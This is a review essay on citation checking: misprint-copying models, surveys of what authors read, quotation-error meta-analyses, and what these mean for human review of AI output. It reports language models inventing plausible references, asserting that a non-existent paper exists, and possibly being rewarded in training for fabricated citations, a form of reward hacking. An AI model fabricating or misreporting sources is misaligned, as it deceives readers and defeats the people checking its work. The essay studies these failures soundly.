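# How often experts check the sources they cite, and what this implies for human oversight of AI

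## What it means to check a source

A citation shows readers where they can check the evidence for a claim. But Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) observe in *GHOSTCITE* that people mostly assume a cited work exists and supports the claim, and rarely verify it. This habit matters more now that language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also supply references, because some of the works they cite do not exist.

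Early in 2026, Google Scholar alerted Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist at the University of Toulouse who works on spotting fabricated papers, that a paper in the *International Dental Journal* had cited him. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026) describes what he found. The cited title resembled that of a preprint he had posted online in 2021 and never formally published. But the reference gave the journal as *Nature*, and its DOI, the permanent identifier for a work, did not lead to his preprint. The dental researchers had used ChatGPT to look for literature. One of them, Brett Duane, said that they had independently reviewed and verified its suggestions, and that this "corrupted citation" had slipped in during drafting. In March the journal corrected the paper to cite the preprint.

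Anyone who saw that entry could have asked four questions: does the work exist, are its details right, have the citing authors read it, and does it support the claim they cite it for? The times below are rough estimates for someone who knows the field and has access to the journals.

| Question | What the checker does | Rough time | What the check can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
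| Does the work exist? | Follows the link or DOI, then searches | Under a minute if the link works, up to an hour if nothing turns up | Works that do not exist | Wrong details, unsupported claims |
| Are the details right? | Compares each field with the publisher's record | One to three minutes | Wrong authors, years or pages, and some disguised inventions | Unsupported claims |
| Has the citer read it? | Asks the citer | No reliable check from outside | Little, beyond what the citer admits | Most unread sources |
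| Does it support the claim? | Opens the source and finds the passage | Ten minutes to an hour or more | Claims that the source does not bear out | Mistakes in the source itself |

Checking that a cited work exists is usually easy when the link works. Failed searches take longer. Xu and colleagues had 16 people check 2,530 references that their software could not match. This took about a month, or about eight references per person per working day if they did nothing else. A failed search also doesn't prove that a work does not exist. An earlier version of İlter's *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17% of the citations in a set of AI survey papers led nowhere. İlter had to correct that version, because most of the missing works that İlter could trace were real, and the software had garbled their identifiers.

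A working link can also mislead. One entry in İlter's set gives the correct identifier for a real paper on a method called Self-Refine, but lists invented authors and adds "with GPT-4" to the title. A checker who clicks the link will find a real paper and may well stop there. Only a checker who compares each field of the citation with the paper will catch the errors, and the author list deserves the closest look. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that when language models name a real biomedical paper, they nearly always get the journal and year right but get the authors wrong about half the time, typically by keeping the first author and inventing the rest.

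Only the citing authors know whether they have read the work. An outsider can at best infer it, for instance when a misprint from one reference list turns up in another.

Checking whether a source supports the claim takes the longest, and it matters most to anyone who means to rely on the claim. It also requires judgment, though perhaps less than one would expect. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, found that independent raters mostly agreed in the studies that measured their agreement. A checker who opens the source also confirms that it exists.

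### Names for the faults

Baethge and Jergas distinguish two kinds of mistake. A **citation error** is a mistake in the details of a reference, such as a misspelled author's name or a wrong page number. A **quotation error** is a mismatch between what a text claims a source shows and what the source contains, whether or not the text uses quotation marks. A quotation error is major if the source does not support the claim at all, and minor otherwise. Their examples come from an early investigation by De Lacey and colleagues. In a minor error, one paper referred to 42 patients where the original had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. In a major error, another paper stated that immediate memory span is intact in Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, and cited sources that never mention the syndrome.

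Suppose a 2010 review article reports the result of a 1998 trial. An author who copies the trial's entry from the review's reference list, without opening the trial report, makes a **copied citation**. The entry may be perfect, and readers cannot tell from the page that it was copied. An author who cites the review as the source of the trial's result makes a **secondary citation**. Baethge and Jergas explain that many researchers count this as an error too, because readers do not find the claim in its original form, the wrong people get the credit, and secondary citations are themselves often inaccurate.

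A **fabricated reference** points to a work that does not exist. People produced and spread these before AI did. Harzing's *The mystery of the phantom reference* describes one example, an article called "The art of writing a scientific article" by Van der Geer and two others. A colleague found it in a publisher's guidelines for authors but could not find it anywhere else. The publisher had made it up to show how a reference should look. Retraction Watch's *The “phantom reference”* (2017) reports that almost 400 papers had cited it.

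The line between a bad citation error and a fabricated reference is not sharp, and Cabanac's case is borderline. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, treats a wrong detail as an ordinary error if the entry still identifies the same work, and as fabrication if it identifies a different one. İlter looks for a publication that matches both the title and the authors. Counts of fabricated references depend partly on which test is used.

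### Who could look

Between ChatGPT's suggestion and Cabanac's alert, many people could have checked the dental reference by following the DOI: Duane and two co-authors, the journal's reviewers and editor, the copy editor, any reader, and any later author who thought of citing the same work. Who can check a source depends on the setting. Opposing counsel and a judge can check the sources in a court filing, and the official who ordered a consultant's report can check the sources in it, but a chatbot's answer may have nobody to check it except the person who typed the question.

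Even when many people handle a paper before publication, few of them may check its sources. In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, the librarian Aaron Tay notes that reviewers focus on method and argument, while copy editors check for consistent formatting. Xu and colleagues think it unrealistic to ask a reviewer to verify a paper's 30 to 50 references.

The supposed author of a fabricated source may become suspicious without searching for it. In *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation*, Williamson (2026), an education researcher who also edits a journal, recalls a manuscript submitted in December 2025 that cited a 2021 article under his name, "Education governance and datafication". The subject fit his work and he had published in the journal named, but the article did not exist. A web search then turned up the same title with a second author, a different year and a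 different journal. It takes luck for a false citation to reach someone who can recognize it this way. Until they look it up, most other people can judge it only by its appearance, which is what language models reproduce best.

### How a language model comes to invent a reference

A language model learns by predicting text, and it learns the standard format of a reference (surnames, year, title, journal, volume, pages) from the many reference lists in its training text. But no rule leads from a paper's title to details such as its page numbers. Unless the model has retained those details from its training text, it fills the gaps with whatever is likely.

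Naddaf and Quill examine one AI-generated reference to an article that does not exist, "Single-session interventions for mental health: Current status and future directions", attributed to Schleider, Abel and Weisz in the *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology* for 2022. Schleider has done research on single-session interventions for teenagers, and Abel and Weisz have both published with Schleider. The volume fits the year, the page range is plausible, and the DOI begins the way that journal's DOIs do. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which each field looks correct by itself but the combination matches no real publication.

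*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains how both main stages of training lead a model to make up an answer rather than leave a gap. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns from an enormous body of text. The researchers prove that, under conditions that pretrained models roughly meet, a model's rate of false output is at least about twice its error rate on the easier task of sorting valid statements from errors. Where facts follow no pattern, as with birthdays, the model has to sort them from memory, which is incomplete. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. When the researchers asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation, they got three different titles with three different years, all of them wrong.

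References are a partial exception, because a well-known paper appears in thousands of reference lists. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, saw no statistical reason why pretraining should lead a model to make things up about facts that recur in its training data, and gave publications as an example. A small test by Niimi (2025), in *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, is consistent with this. GPT-4.1 reproduced the details of computer science papers almost word for word when they had about 1,000 citations or more, and did worse on papers with fewer. So the risk is greatest for obscure works, which readers are also least likely to know.

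In the later stage, post-training, developers tune the model toward answers that people prefer and that score well on tests. Most tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so Kalai and colleagues argue that a model that always guesses will outscore one that sometimes answers "I don't know". Naboulsi found that asking for citations sharply raised fabrication in post-trained models, but generally not in models that had only been pretrained. Naboulsi suggests that training may reward made-up citations because they look as well supported as real ones to an evaluator who doesn't check them, but grants that the models could simply be following the instruction to cite. When Topaz and colleagues asked 26 models, without web search, to supply a missing biomedical reference, Claude Opus 4.8 refused about half the time and had the lowest share of fabricated references,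 10%. The highest share, from a small model, was 98%.

Many chatbots now search the web before they answer, so they have much less need to write from memory. Some academic search tools go further. In one design that Tay describes, the model writes only a code for each document it has retrieved. Ordinary software then checks the code against the database and inserts the full reference, so the model cannot make one up.

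A chatbot that searches the open web has no such closed list, and the web already contains fabricated references. Google Scholar creates entries for some works that it has found only in other papers' reference lists. When Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to find a non-existent paper by Williamson and a co-author, the chatbot replied that the paper existed and cited as evidence a page from another journal that had cited it. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) warns that models can also corrupt details while processing search results. Search is also not always switched on. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) reports that several models released in 2026, when tested offline, cited far more than their predecessors and produced more fabricated references per answer. It conjectures that these models had learned to cite with a search tool and kept citing without one.

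Even a perfect search tool could confirm only that a cited work exists. The work may still not support the sentence that cites it, and finding that out takes far longer than clicking a link.

### The human in the loop

A common safeguard against all this is a **human in the loop**, meaning that a person must review or approve what an AI system produces before anyone uses it. Naddaf and Quill report that publishers' AI policies require human oversight. The safeguard depends on the person noticing what the AI made up. By Duane's account, people were doing this job on the dental paper, and the reference still got through.

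Whether the assumption holds depends on how often people check sources and what they find. The **check rate** is the share of sources that a person opens or looks up. The **detection rate** is the share of faulty sources that a person identifies as faulty when checking them. Their product is the **catch rate**, the share of all faulty sources that the person catches. The detection rate varies with the kind of check. Following the DOI would have exposed the Cabanac entry, but following the link in the Self-Refine entry would have seemed to confirm it. A low check rate limits the catch rate however careful the checks are, unless something about the faulty entries makes people more likely to check them.

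Citations are a good place to test the assumption because it is almost always possible to establish whether a work exists. After İlter searched by hand, the existence of only four out of 9,012 references remained in doubt. By contrast, experts can argue for years over whether an AI system's diagnosis or legal argument was sound. A reference also includes the details needed to find the work, so few checks on AI output take less effort. Reviewers may regard references as minor and save their attention for the reasoning, in which case a poor record on references would understate what they catch elsewhere. But reasoning is harder to check, since there is no link to follow and often no agreed answer.

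## How many authors go back to the source they cite

The author who cites a source is the first person who can check it. Researchers have mostly measured indirectly how often authors do this, by tracing misprints from one reference list to another or by asking authors what they read. A direct measure would be to watch authors at work and count the sources they open.

### What repeated misprints show

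Many misprints in reference lists are identical. Simkin and Roychowdhury (2002), in *Read before you cite!*, used this fact to estimate how many citations authors copy. Authors who take a page number from the original may mistype a digit, but they will seldom make the same mistake by chance, so a repeated misprint was probably copied from another paper's reference list.

Simkin and Roychowdhury's main example is a 1973 physics paper by Kosterlitz and Thouless. In late 2002 the citation database of the Institute for Scientific Information (ISI) listed 4,301 citations of it, and 196 of these had a wrong volume, page number or year. But the 196 contained only 45 distinct misprints, and the most common one appeared 78 times. Simkin and Roychowdhury treated two misprints as the same only if every digit of the volume, page and year agreed.

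Someone must have made each of the 45 misprints first. The other 151 citations repeat a misprint that was already in print, so Simkin and Roychowdhury class them as copied. They give the first 45 the benefit of the doubt and assume that those authors worked from the original. Let T be the total number of misprints, D the number of distinct ones, and R the share of citers who take the details from the original. The first estimate is then

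R ≈ D/T = 45/196 ≈ 23%.

*Theory of citing* (Simkin and Roychowdhury, 2011) shows that two biases in this estimate roughly cancel. The estimate may be too high because some of the 45 probably mistyped an entry they were copying. It may be too low because copiers inherit other people's misprints as well as making their own, so a sample of misprinted citations contains too many copiers. Later authors copied each misprint about 3.4 times on average (151/45), counting copies of copies. They didn't know it was wrong, so they presumably copied correct entries about as often. Each entry taken from the original paper therefore has about 3.4 copies, so such entries make up 1/(1 + 3.4) of the total, which is again 23%.

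Simkin and Roychowdhury (2005), in *Stochastic modeling of citation slips*, turn this reasoning into a model. Each new citer comes across the reference in some paper that already cites the work. With probability R, the citer takes the details from the original. With probability 1 − R, the citer copies the entry as it stands. Either way, the citer makes a new misprint with probability M. Each new citation therefore adds, on average, this many misprints to the total:

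M + (1 − R)(1 − M) × T/N

Here N is the number of citations so far. The first term is the chance of a new misprint. The second is the chance that the citer copies, makes no new mistake, and happens to copy an entry that was already wrong. After many citations the share of wrong entries settles at

T/N = M/(R + M − RM).

The number of distinct misprints is about N × M, because each new misprint is almost always a different one. Substituting D/N for M and solving for R gives

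R = (D/T) × (N − T)/(N − D).

For the 1973 paper, the corrected figure is (45/196) × (4,105/4,256), or about 22%. The correction is small because only about 1% of citers make a new misprint.

A larger correction is needed because misprints took time to build up. The first entry was correct, so early copiers mostly copied correct entries. To reach 196 misprints, authors must therefore have copied more often than the simple formula implies. Simkin and Roychowdhury adjusted the formula for this, and also ran the model a million times over a range of values of R to see how often it produced exactly the observed number of misprints. They applied all these methods to twelve famous physics papers from 1969 to 1989, because misprints are rare and only very highly cited papers have enough of them.

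| Method | R for the 1973 paper | Range over the twelve papers |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct misprints divided by all misprints | 23% | 12% to 58% |
| Formula above | 22% | 11% to 58% |
| Formula adjusted for the slow start | 17% | 17% to 57%, with no solution for one paper |
| Simulation (median) | 15% | 10% to 49% |

When they assumed that R was the same for all twelve papers, their simulations gave a median R of 18% and a 95% probability that R was below 34%. They conclude that authors copy about 70–90% of scientific citations from other papers' reference lists.

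A single value of R fits the twelve papers well enough to pass a statistical test, but with so few papers the test could easily miss real differences. Pooling all the misprints gives the 27% that Simkin and Roychowdhury report as the average of the simplest estimate, but half of those misprints come from two papers. Counting each paper equally gives an average of 35%.

The model also fits some of the data poorly. For the paper with no solution, the database had 263 misprints, but the adjusted formula predicts only 239 even if every citer copies. Simkin and Roychowdhury attribute the difference to chance, since about 5% of their simulations with R at 20% produced at least 263. The model also predicts how steeply the frequency of misprints falls from the most common to the rarest. For the 1973 paper, the observed decline is slightly too steep to fit without a negative R. They reply that the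 steepness is a poor guide to R when R is small, which is why they estimated R from the total number of misprints.

Even by their own account, the figure of about 20% applies only to famous papers. R describes citers who found the work through another paper's reference list, but some citers find it directly. Those direct finds make almost no difference for a paper with thousands of citations, but for a paper with ten citations, the model implies that about four of the ten citers consulted the original. Using the citation counts of papers in the journal *Physical Review D*, they estimate that authors consulted the original for about a third of citations overall.

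### Objections to the misprint estimate

In 2002 Simkin and Roychowdhury argued that repeated misprints were unlikely to arise by chance, because they counted 10,000 ways to get one digit wrong in a four-digit page number. The correct number is 36, because each of the four digits can be replaced by nine others. Critics pointed out that some misprints are much more likely than others, so two authors might make the same one independently. Simkin and Roychowdhury then examined the misprints and found that about two thirds involved a single wrong digit, a missing or extra digit, or two swapped digits in the page number. A typical reference has more than fifty likely misprints of this kind. If each had a 1 in 50 chance, the most common one should have appeared about 4 times among the 196 misprints, but it appeared 78 times.

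That answer is convincing for the most common misprint, but less convincing for those that appeared only two or three times. But the most common misprint accounts for 77 copies, so even if every other repeat were a coincidence, which is very unlikely, the simple estimate of R would rise only to 61%.

The database also contained errors of its own. Simkin and Roychowdhury looked up 88 citations that ISI had recorded with a misprint, and in 16 of them the citing article had the right volume, page and year. They regard this as tolerable noise. Repeated identical errors by ISI would be a more serious problem, because they would look exactly like copying. ISI may also have corrected some authors' misprints, but Simkin and Roychowdhury had no way to tell how many.

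A physicist who gets a page number wrong once may reuse the entry in later papers, alone or with co-authors. Simkin and Roychowdhury tried two ways to correct for this with the 1973 paper. The first counts repeats by overlapping groups of authors only once, which removes 39 misprints and gives 45/157. The second treats the 11 repeats by people who first made the misprint as original misprints, not copies, which gives 56/196. Both raise the estimate from 23% to 29%.

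A more basic objection is that people who copy a reference may still have read the paper. Simkin and Roychowdhury concede that they cannot prove these people hadn't read it, but think that is the simplest explanation. They argue that before the internet, typing a reference from the original took about as little effort as copying it from a reference list, so someone with the paper at hand had little reason to copy. They also argue that someone who used a misprinted reference to find the paper would probably have noticed the misprint.

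These arguments work less well for an author who read the paper years earlier and needs only the page number, which must be common with famous papers, than for one who has it on the desk while writing. Klitzing, Hoekstra and Strijbos (2019), in *Literature practices*, surveyed researchers in psychology and education about a recent article. Respondents said they had already known, on average, 62% of their sources before they began searching.

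The 2002 paper's definition of a "reader" can also lead to an overcount. It includes anyone who consulted a trusted source while compiling the reference list, and a trusted source can be a reliable database. An author who took the details from a database and never opened the cited paper would count as a reader.

R is therefore better understood as the share of citations for which the author went back to the original, or to a good record of it, while writing. This may be a more useful measure of checking than the share of authors who ever read the paper. An author who cites from memory, or from someone else's list, cannot notice that the source differs slightly from their claim.

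An earlier count by R. N. Broadus seems to show less copying. In 1983 Broadus examined 148 papers that cited both a well-known book and a paper whose title the book had got wrong. In 34 of them, or 23%, the title contained the book's mistake. This is the share who copied, unlike the 23% for the 1973 physics paper, which is the share who did not. Simkin and Roychowdhury reply that Broadus could detect copying only from the book or from papers that had repeated its mistake. An author who copied the correct title from another reference list would look like one who had consulted the original, so 23% is close to a minimum for copying in Broadus's sample. They offer no separate evidence about the other 114 papers, so how much higher the true figure was is a guess.

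Simkin and Roychowdhury also point out that copying can explain why a few papers become so famous. In a second model, each author picks five papers at random, cites them, and copies each of their references with a probability of 14%. This predicts that about 44 of 18,500 papers in *Physical Review D* would receive at least 500 citations, and 44 did. But they chose the values of five and 14% to fit the data, and other explanations for why well-cited papers attract more citations can produce a similar pattern. The model would also make the same prediction if authors read every paper whose reference they copied.

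It would be hard to repeat the misprint study today. In the survey that Xu and colleagues ran alongside their audit of published papers, 61 of 84 respondents said they mainly got reference details from Google Scholar's "Cite" button. If a Google Scholar entry is wrong, hundreds of authors may reproduce the mistake without looking at one another's papers. Some might count as readers by the 2002 definition, because they consulted a database. The old misprints remain good evidence that copying was routine for famous physics papers in the decades before 2002, but they are weak evidence of current habits.

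### What authors say they read

Surveys can ask researchers directly whether they have read what they cite, although the answers depend on memory and honesty. *Ethical Shades of Gray* (Artino, Driessen and Maggio, 2019) reports a 2017 survey of 590 researchers who study the education of health professionals, in which 49.5% said they had cited articles they had not read. Of the 43 practices in the questionnaire, only adding authors who did not qualify for authorship was more common.

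Schneider, Allum and colleagues (2024), in *Is something rotten in the state of Denmark?*, found an even higher share. They surveyed 3,402 researchers at Danish universities and 1,307 at universities in Austria, Croatia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Of those asked, 59% in Denmark and 60% elsewhere admitted that in their recent publications they had cited literature without reading it. They note that Necker's survey of European economists found 52%.

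These percentages count people who left a cited source unread at least once, so a researcher who skipped one source in five years counts the same as one who skips most of them. The percentages don't show that authors leave half of their sources unread.

Schneider and colleagues try to separate how many researchers use a practice from how often it occurs. Their respondents rated how often they used each practice on a scale from 0, for none of their recent publications, to 6, for all of them. "Use" is the share of respondents who chose anything above 0. The researchers calculate "prevalence" by multiplying that share by the average rating among those who admitted the practice, divided by 6. If 20% admit a practice and their average rating is 1.9, the prevalence is 20% × 1.9/6, or about 6%. Across the 25 practices in the survey, use was about three times as high as prevalence. No practice had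 a prevalence above 27%, so the prevalence of citing unread work must be less than half its use, which was 59% or 60%.

Even this lower figure measures publications rather than references, so a paper with one unread source among forty counts as much as a paper whose author read none. Schneider and colleagues also suspect that the rating task was too hard, since few people can recall how many of their recent papers involved a particular shortcut. Only 22% of the Danish researchers and 4% of the others completed the survey.

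The wording of the question makes a large difference. In *Questionable Research Practices and Misconduct Among Norwegian Researchers*, only about 20% of respondents admitted that in the last three years they had copied other people's citations to create the impression of having consulted a source. *A Probe into Causes of Non-citation Based on Survey Data* (2015) asked for reasons for citing a paper, and 22 respondents (11%) chose copying from another paper's references. The populations differ, but the Norwegian respondents also had to admit to a pretence, while the Danish respondents were asked only whether they had cited something unread. Schneider and colleagues think that people admit more readily to practices that their field accepts, and citing unread work was among the three practices their respondents admitted most often.

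It is better to ask authors what they did for one particular paper. Klitzing and colleagues asked this of researchers who were first authors on articles published in 2016 in five psychology and education journals. Of the 104 who answered, only 24 said they had read every source in full. About a third (33 of 103) said they had cited secondary sources they had not read or had read only in part.

But reading part of a source is very different from not opening it. When asked which sections they focus on, 84% of the respondents named the results, 68% the methods and 67% the abstract. An author who cites a finding after reading the results section has probably done the most important check, even without reading the introduction. The 77% who had not read everything in full therefore include both careful and careless authors.

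The same survey suggests how unread sources get into papers and stay there. Editors had asked 55 of 102 respondents to add a source, and every respondent asked to add or remove sources complied at least in part. An author who adds a source at an editor's request, shortly before publication, has little reason to study it. Authors also seldom hear about their mistakes. Half of the respondents felt that a colleague had cited them inaccurately, but only 10 of the 54 who answered the follow-up question had told the colleague. Years of experience made no detectable difference to whether authors took these shortcuts, but a moderate difference could easily go undetected in a sample of about 100.

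### How well authors know a given reference

Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2020), in *Status drives how we cite*, came closer to measuring what share of references authors know. They chose papers from 2015, wrote to the authors, and asked each about two works the paper had cited. The 9,380 authors who answered rated their knowledge of about 17,400 references from 1 to 5. At level 1 the author knew only the main findings, at level 2 also the data and methods, and at level 3 also some of the limitations. At level 5 the author knew the work as well as their own.

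The average rating was 3.07, and fewer than a quarter of the ratings were at the lowest level. If these ratings are accurate, authors knew both the methods and the findings of more than three quarters of the works they cited. This is hard to reconcile with a model in which four in five authors who cited a famous paper never went back to the original.

Part of the gap is real, since an author can know a paper well and still copy its reference. But the survey also had features that would raise the scores. It had no "I have not read this" option, so the lowest answer available to an author who had never opened the work was that they knew its main findings. Authors skipped the questions about references they did not remember, which are probably the ones they were least likely to have read. Only 15% of the authors who received the email reached the end of the survey. Teplitskiy and colleagues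 conclude that researchers know many of their references no better than they could from reading the abstract.

The survey and the misprint model also give different results for famous papers. In the model, a smaller share of the people who cite a highly cited paper have read it, because more of them find it through reference lists. In the survey, Teplitskiy and colleagues found that a given author tends to know highly cited works slightly better than less cited ones. The difference is only about 0.12 points for each tenfold increase in citations, so fame seems to make little difference.

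The survey is more useful for showing which references authors know least. Their knowledge was about a full point lower for works they found while drafting the manuscript than for works they knew before the project began, and about half a point lower when a co-author had added the reference. Authors also said that 54% of their references had little or no influence on the research. Many of the works found during drafting support a background statement that the author already believed, which is a reason to worry less about the author's own results. But a later reader cannot tell from the reference list which works the author studied and which were added late.

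A chatbot is also a natural tool for late searches for something to cite. Of the 75 AI users in the survey by Xu and colleagues, 15 said they used AI to fill a gap where they needed a citation. Duane explained that the false reference to Cabanac's work slipped in during drafting, which fits this pattern.

### What the GHOSTCITE survey adds

Xu and colleagues received 94 valid survey responses, mainly from people who work on AI or computer security. Of these respondents, 39 said they had at some point copied and pasted a reference entry from the internet without checking it, and 26 of the 39 said they did so rarely. Xu and colleagues report this as 41.5% of authors copying and pasting entries without checking them, although 14 of the 94 respondents had never published a peer-reviewed paper. The result also doesn't show how many respondents had read their sources, since someone can study a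 paper closely and then paste in whatever entry Google Scholar supplies.

In the same survey, 48 of 84 respondents said they verify "every single time" that a cited paper contains the claim they attribute to it, and another 20 said they do so most of the time. But 38 of the 84 were willing to cite a paper from its abstract or title if they could not get the full text. Among the AI users, 13 of 75 had cited an AI-suggested paper without reading the full text.

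Xu and colleagues suspect that respondents exaggerated their diligence, because 86.7% said they verify references while 41.5% admitted to a risky practice. The suspicion is reasonable for any survey of this kind, but these two figures do not support it well. The 86.7% appears to be the 65 of 75 AI users who said they always check AI-supplied references elsewhere, even when every detail looks right. A person could do that and still sometimes paste an unchecked entry from a website. The two answers may differ simply because people trust Google Scholar more than they trust a chatbot.

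If 86.7% of users really looked up every reference from an AI tool, they would miss few fabricated ones. They had reason to be careful, since 31 of the 75 said they often or very often came across non-existent papers when they asked a chatbot for references. But the 86.7% is self-reported, and the questionnaire had just reminded users of the danger. They may check less when a deadline is approaching.

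Xu and colleagues also asked 30 people with reviewing experience about the manuscripts they review. They report that 76.7% do not check references thoroughly, which combines 18 reviewers who skim the reference section with 5 who do not check it at all. Of the 30, 28 said they look for important work that the manuscript leaves out, but only 10 said they look at whether the cited papers exist. Just 2 frequently click on a DOI to see whether a paper is real, while 15 rarely or never do. This may help explain why 24 had never suspected a submission of containing fabricated references. Because the sample is so small, all of these shares could be off by 15 percentage points or more.

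Xu and colleagues asked all 94 respondents who is mainly responsible for verifying that cited works are authentic, and 86 said the authors. Seventy thought peer review was ineffective or not very effective at catching mistakes in the details of references.

### The case for trusting colleagues

Reading every source takes a lot of time. The Scientist reported on a survey of more than 800 academics, who spent slightly more than 30 minutes on each article they read. At that rate, a paper with 30 to 50 references needs 15 to 25 hours of reading, on top of everything the author reads but doesn't cite, so authors have to be selective. *Do "bad" citations have "good" effects?* (2023) describes how researchers try to read the best papers first and, because quality is hard to judge at a glance, go by the author's standing or the number of citations.

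Relying on others also has a principled defence. In "Epistemic Dependence" (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argued that a person can have good reason to believe something without having the evidence for it, as long as they have good reason to think someone else does. One of his examples is a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment alone. On this view, a scientist who refused to accept anything on trust would know far less and be no better a scientist. An author who accepts a respected review's summary of a 1998 trial may be more likely to get it right than one who reads the trial report in a hurry and without the reviewer's training.

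Hardwig's argument holds only if there is good reason to think that somebody looked at the evidence. A careful review article usually meets this condition, but an arbitrary paper that mentions the trial in its introduction may not. If only one citer in five went back to the original, an author who copies from a randomly chosen citer has a four-in-five chance of relying on someone who also copied. When a language model has invented a reference, nobody has looked at the evidence, because the cited work doesn't exist.

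Even when hundreds of papers cite a work, far fewer researchers have examined it if most copied the reference. Citation counts still affect how researchers judge a work. In an experiment within their survey, Teplitskiy and colleagues showed some authors how often other papers had cited the works they were rating. For works with fewer citations than the median, seeing the count lowered the authors' ratings of overall quality by about 3 points out of 100, even though these authors had already chosen to cite the works.

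Hardwig's defence also concerns what an author may reasonably believe, but a citation implies that the author has read the source. Klitzing and colleagues point out that the American Psychological Association's style guide treats citations this way. An author who trusts the review can cite it. This is a secondary citation, with the faults that Baethge and Jergas describe, but readers can at least see that the author is relying on the review. If the author copies the reference to the trial instead, readers will think that one more person has checked the trial.

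## How often the cited source supports the claim

Whether a cited source supports a claim is a separate question from whether the author read the source, because an author can describe an unread source correctly or misunderstand one they have read. Since the 1980s, researchers, mostly in medicine, have tried to answer the first question by obtaining the cited sources and comparing them with the claims.

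### How a quotation-error study works

The researchers usually choose a few journals in one specialty and draw references at random from recent issues. They obtain each cited work, find the sentences in the citing paper that rely on it, and look for the passage that should support them. In the more careful studies, at least two people who know the field do this independently and then discuss their disagreements. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) reviewed 28 such studies and found that 25 used random sampling, but only 15 used independent raters.

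The raters then grade each mismatch. De Lacey's two cases, the miscounted patients and the unsupported claim about Korsakoff's syndrome, are easy to grade, but others are harder. Mogull (2017), in *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles*, counts as a major error one paper's statement that its human subjects had too little lead in their blood to expect kidney trouble. The paper cited a study of rats poisoned when young, whose kidney trouble persisted after their blood lead had returned to normal. Mogull's example of a minor error is a paper's statement that there was no link between vitamin A in the blood and later cancer, which cited a source that had found no link with breast cancer. A doctor advising a patient about lung cancer might consider that error major.

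Some studies use kappa to measure how well their raters agree. Kappa is 0 when two raters agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Baethge and Jergas found a figure for seven studies, and the average was 0.73, which is good. But one surgical study calculated kappa separately for minor errors and got only 0.26. Counts of major errors are more trustworthy than counts of minor ones.

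Jergas and Baethge excluded from their count any reference that was too garbled to trace. This would also have excluded fabricated references, so quotation-error rates apply only to sources that someone could find.

### One in six in medicine

The 2025 meta-analysis by Baethge and Jergas pools 46 studies of 32,074 quotations (statements attributed to a source) from medical texts published between 1984 and 2022.

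| Kind of error | Studies | Average | 95% confidence interval | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All quotation errors | 46 | 16.9% | 14.1–20.0% | 5–46% |
| Major | 36 | 8.0% | 6.4–10.0% | 2–26% |
| Minor | 36 | 7.8% | 5.7–10.5% | 1–38% |
| Secondary citations | 18 | 5.3% | 3.3–8.5% | 1–36% |

The last three rows don't add up to the first, because different sets of studies reported each kind of error and many counted secondary citations as minor errors.

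The confidence interval covers uncertainty about the average of all such studies, while the prediction interval is the range in which the error rate would probably fall if someone did one more study, with its own journals and raters. A paper that cites sources 40 times contains about seven quotation errors at the average rate, and two or eighteen at the ends of the prediction interval. The average is a reasonable figure for medicine as a whole, but it poorly predicts the rate in any one journal, and is even less reliable for any one paper.

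Part of this spread reflects real differences between journals. Mogull compares two studies of orthopaedic journals from about the same time, which found error rates of 34% and 18%. For the two journals that both studies covered, the rates were close: 22.8% and 20.0% for one journal, and 15.8% and 16.2% for the other. The overall gap may therefore have come from the journals that the studies did not share.

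In the first of these studies, in 1985, De Lacey and colleagues found errors in 15% of 300 references, and Baethge and Jergas see no improvement since then. Their estimated trend is almost exactly flat, but the margin of error allows for a fall from 17% to about 13% over ten years, or a rise to about 20%. They could therefore have missed a slow improvement, but not a large one. Nearly all the quotations predate ChatGPT, and Baethge and Jergas suggest that their estimate may be among the last largely unaffected by AI.

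Readers can't rely much on a journal's prestige to judge whether its citations are accurate. Journals with higher impact factors, meaning more citations per article, had slightly fewer errors, but the correlation was only −0.25 and barely statistically significant. Errors also occur in quotations that matter to the citing paper's argument. In an earlier study of psychiatric papers, Baethge rated 21% of the wrong quotations as highly important to the citing paper's message, 74% as moderately important and 5% as negligible.

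### Errors per reference or per quotation

The 2015 review put the total error rate at 25.4%, and ten years later the same two researchers found 16.9%. The difference comes almost entirely from their using a different denominator, so it is little evidence that authors had become more careful.

Suppose a paper lists 10 sources and cites them 16 times, each time for a different statement. Three of the statements are wrong, and two of those three cite the same source. A study could report this in at least three ways.

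| What the researcher counts | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong statements, out of all statements | 3/16 | 19% |
| Wrong statements, per source listed | 3/10 | 30% |
| Sources with at least one wrong statement | 2/10 | 20% |

The second figure is not really a percentage, since a paper that cites each source several times could score above 100%. Jergas and Baethge nevertheless preferred it in 2015 where a study offered a choice.

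Mogull recalculated the error rate for 15 studies, which had found 804 errors in 3,337 references, or 0.241 errors per reference. Most of the studies had not reported the number of quotations, meaning statements that cite a reference. In the four that had, the average reference was cited 1.66 times. Mogull applied this ratio to the rest and estimated a total of about 5,535 quotations, which gives an error rate of 14.5%. This rate excludes secondary citations where the data allowed. Nearly two thirds of the errors were major, so about 9% of all quotations had a major error, close to the 8.0% in the 2025 meta-analysis.

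In 2025 Baethge and Jergas made a similar adjustment, using a ratio of 1.56, for the 22 studies that had not reported a number of quotations. When they applied it to the 28 studies from their first review, that review's figure fell from 25.4% to 17.0%.

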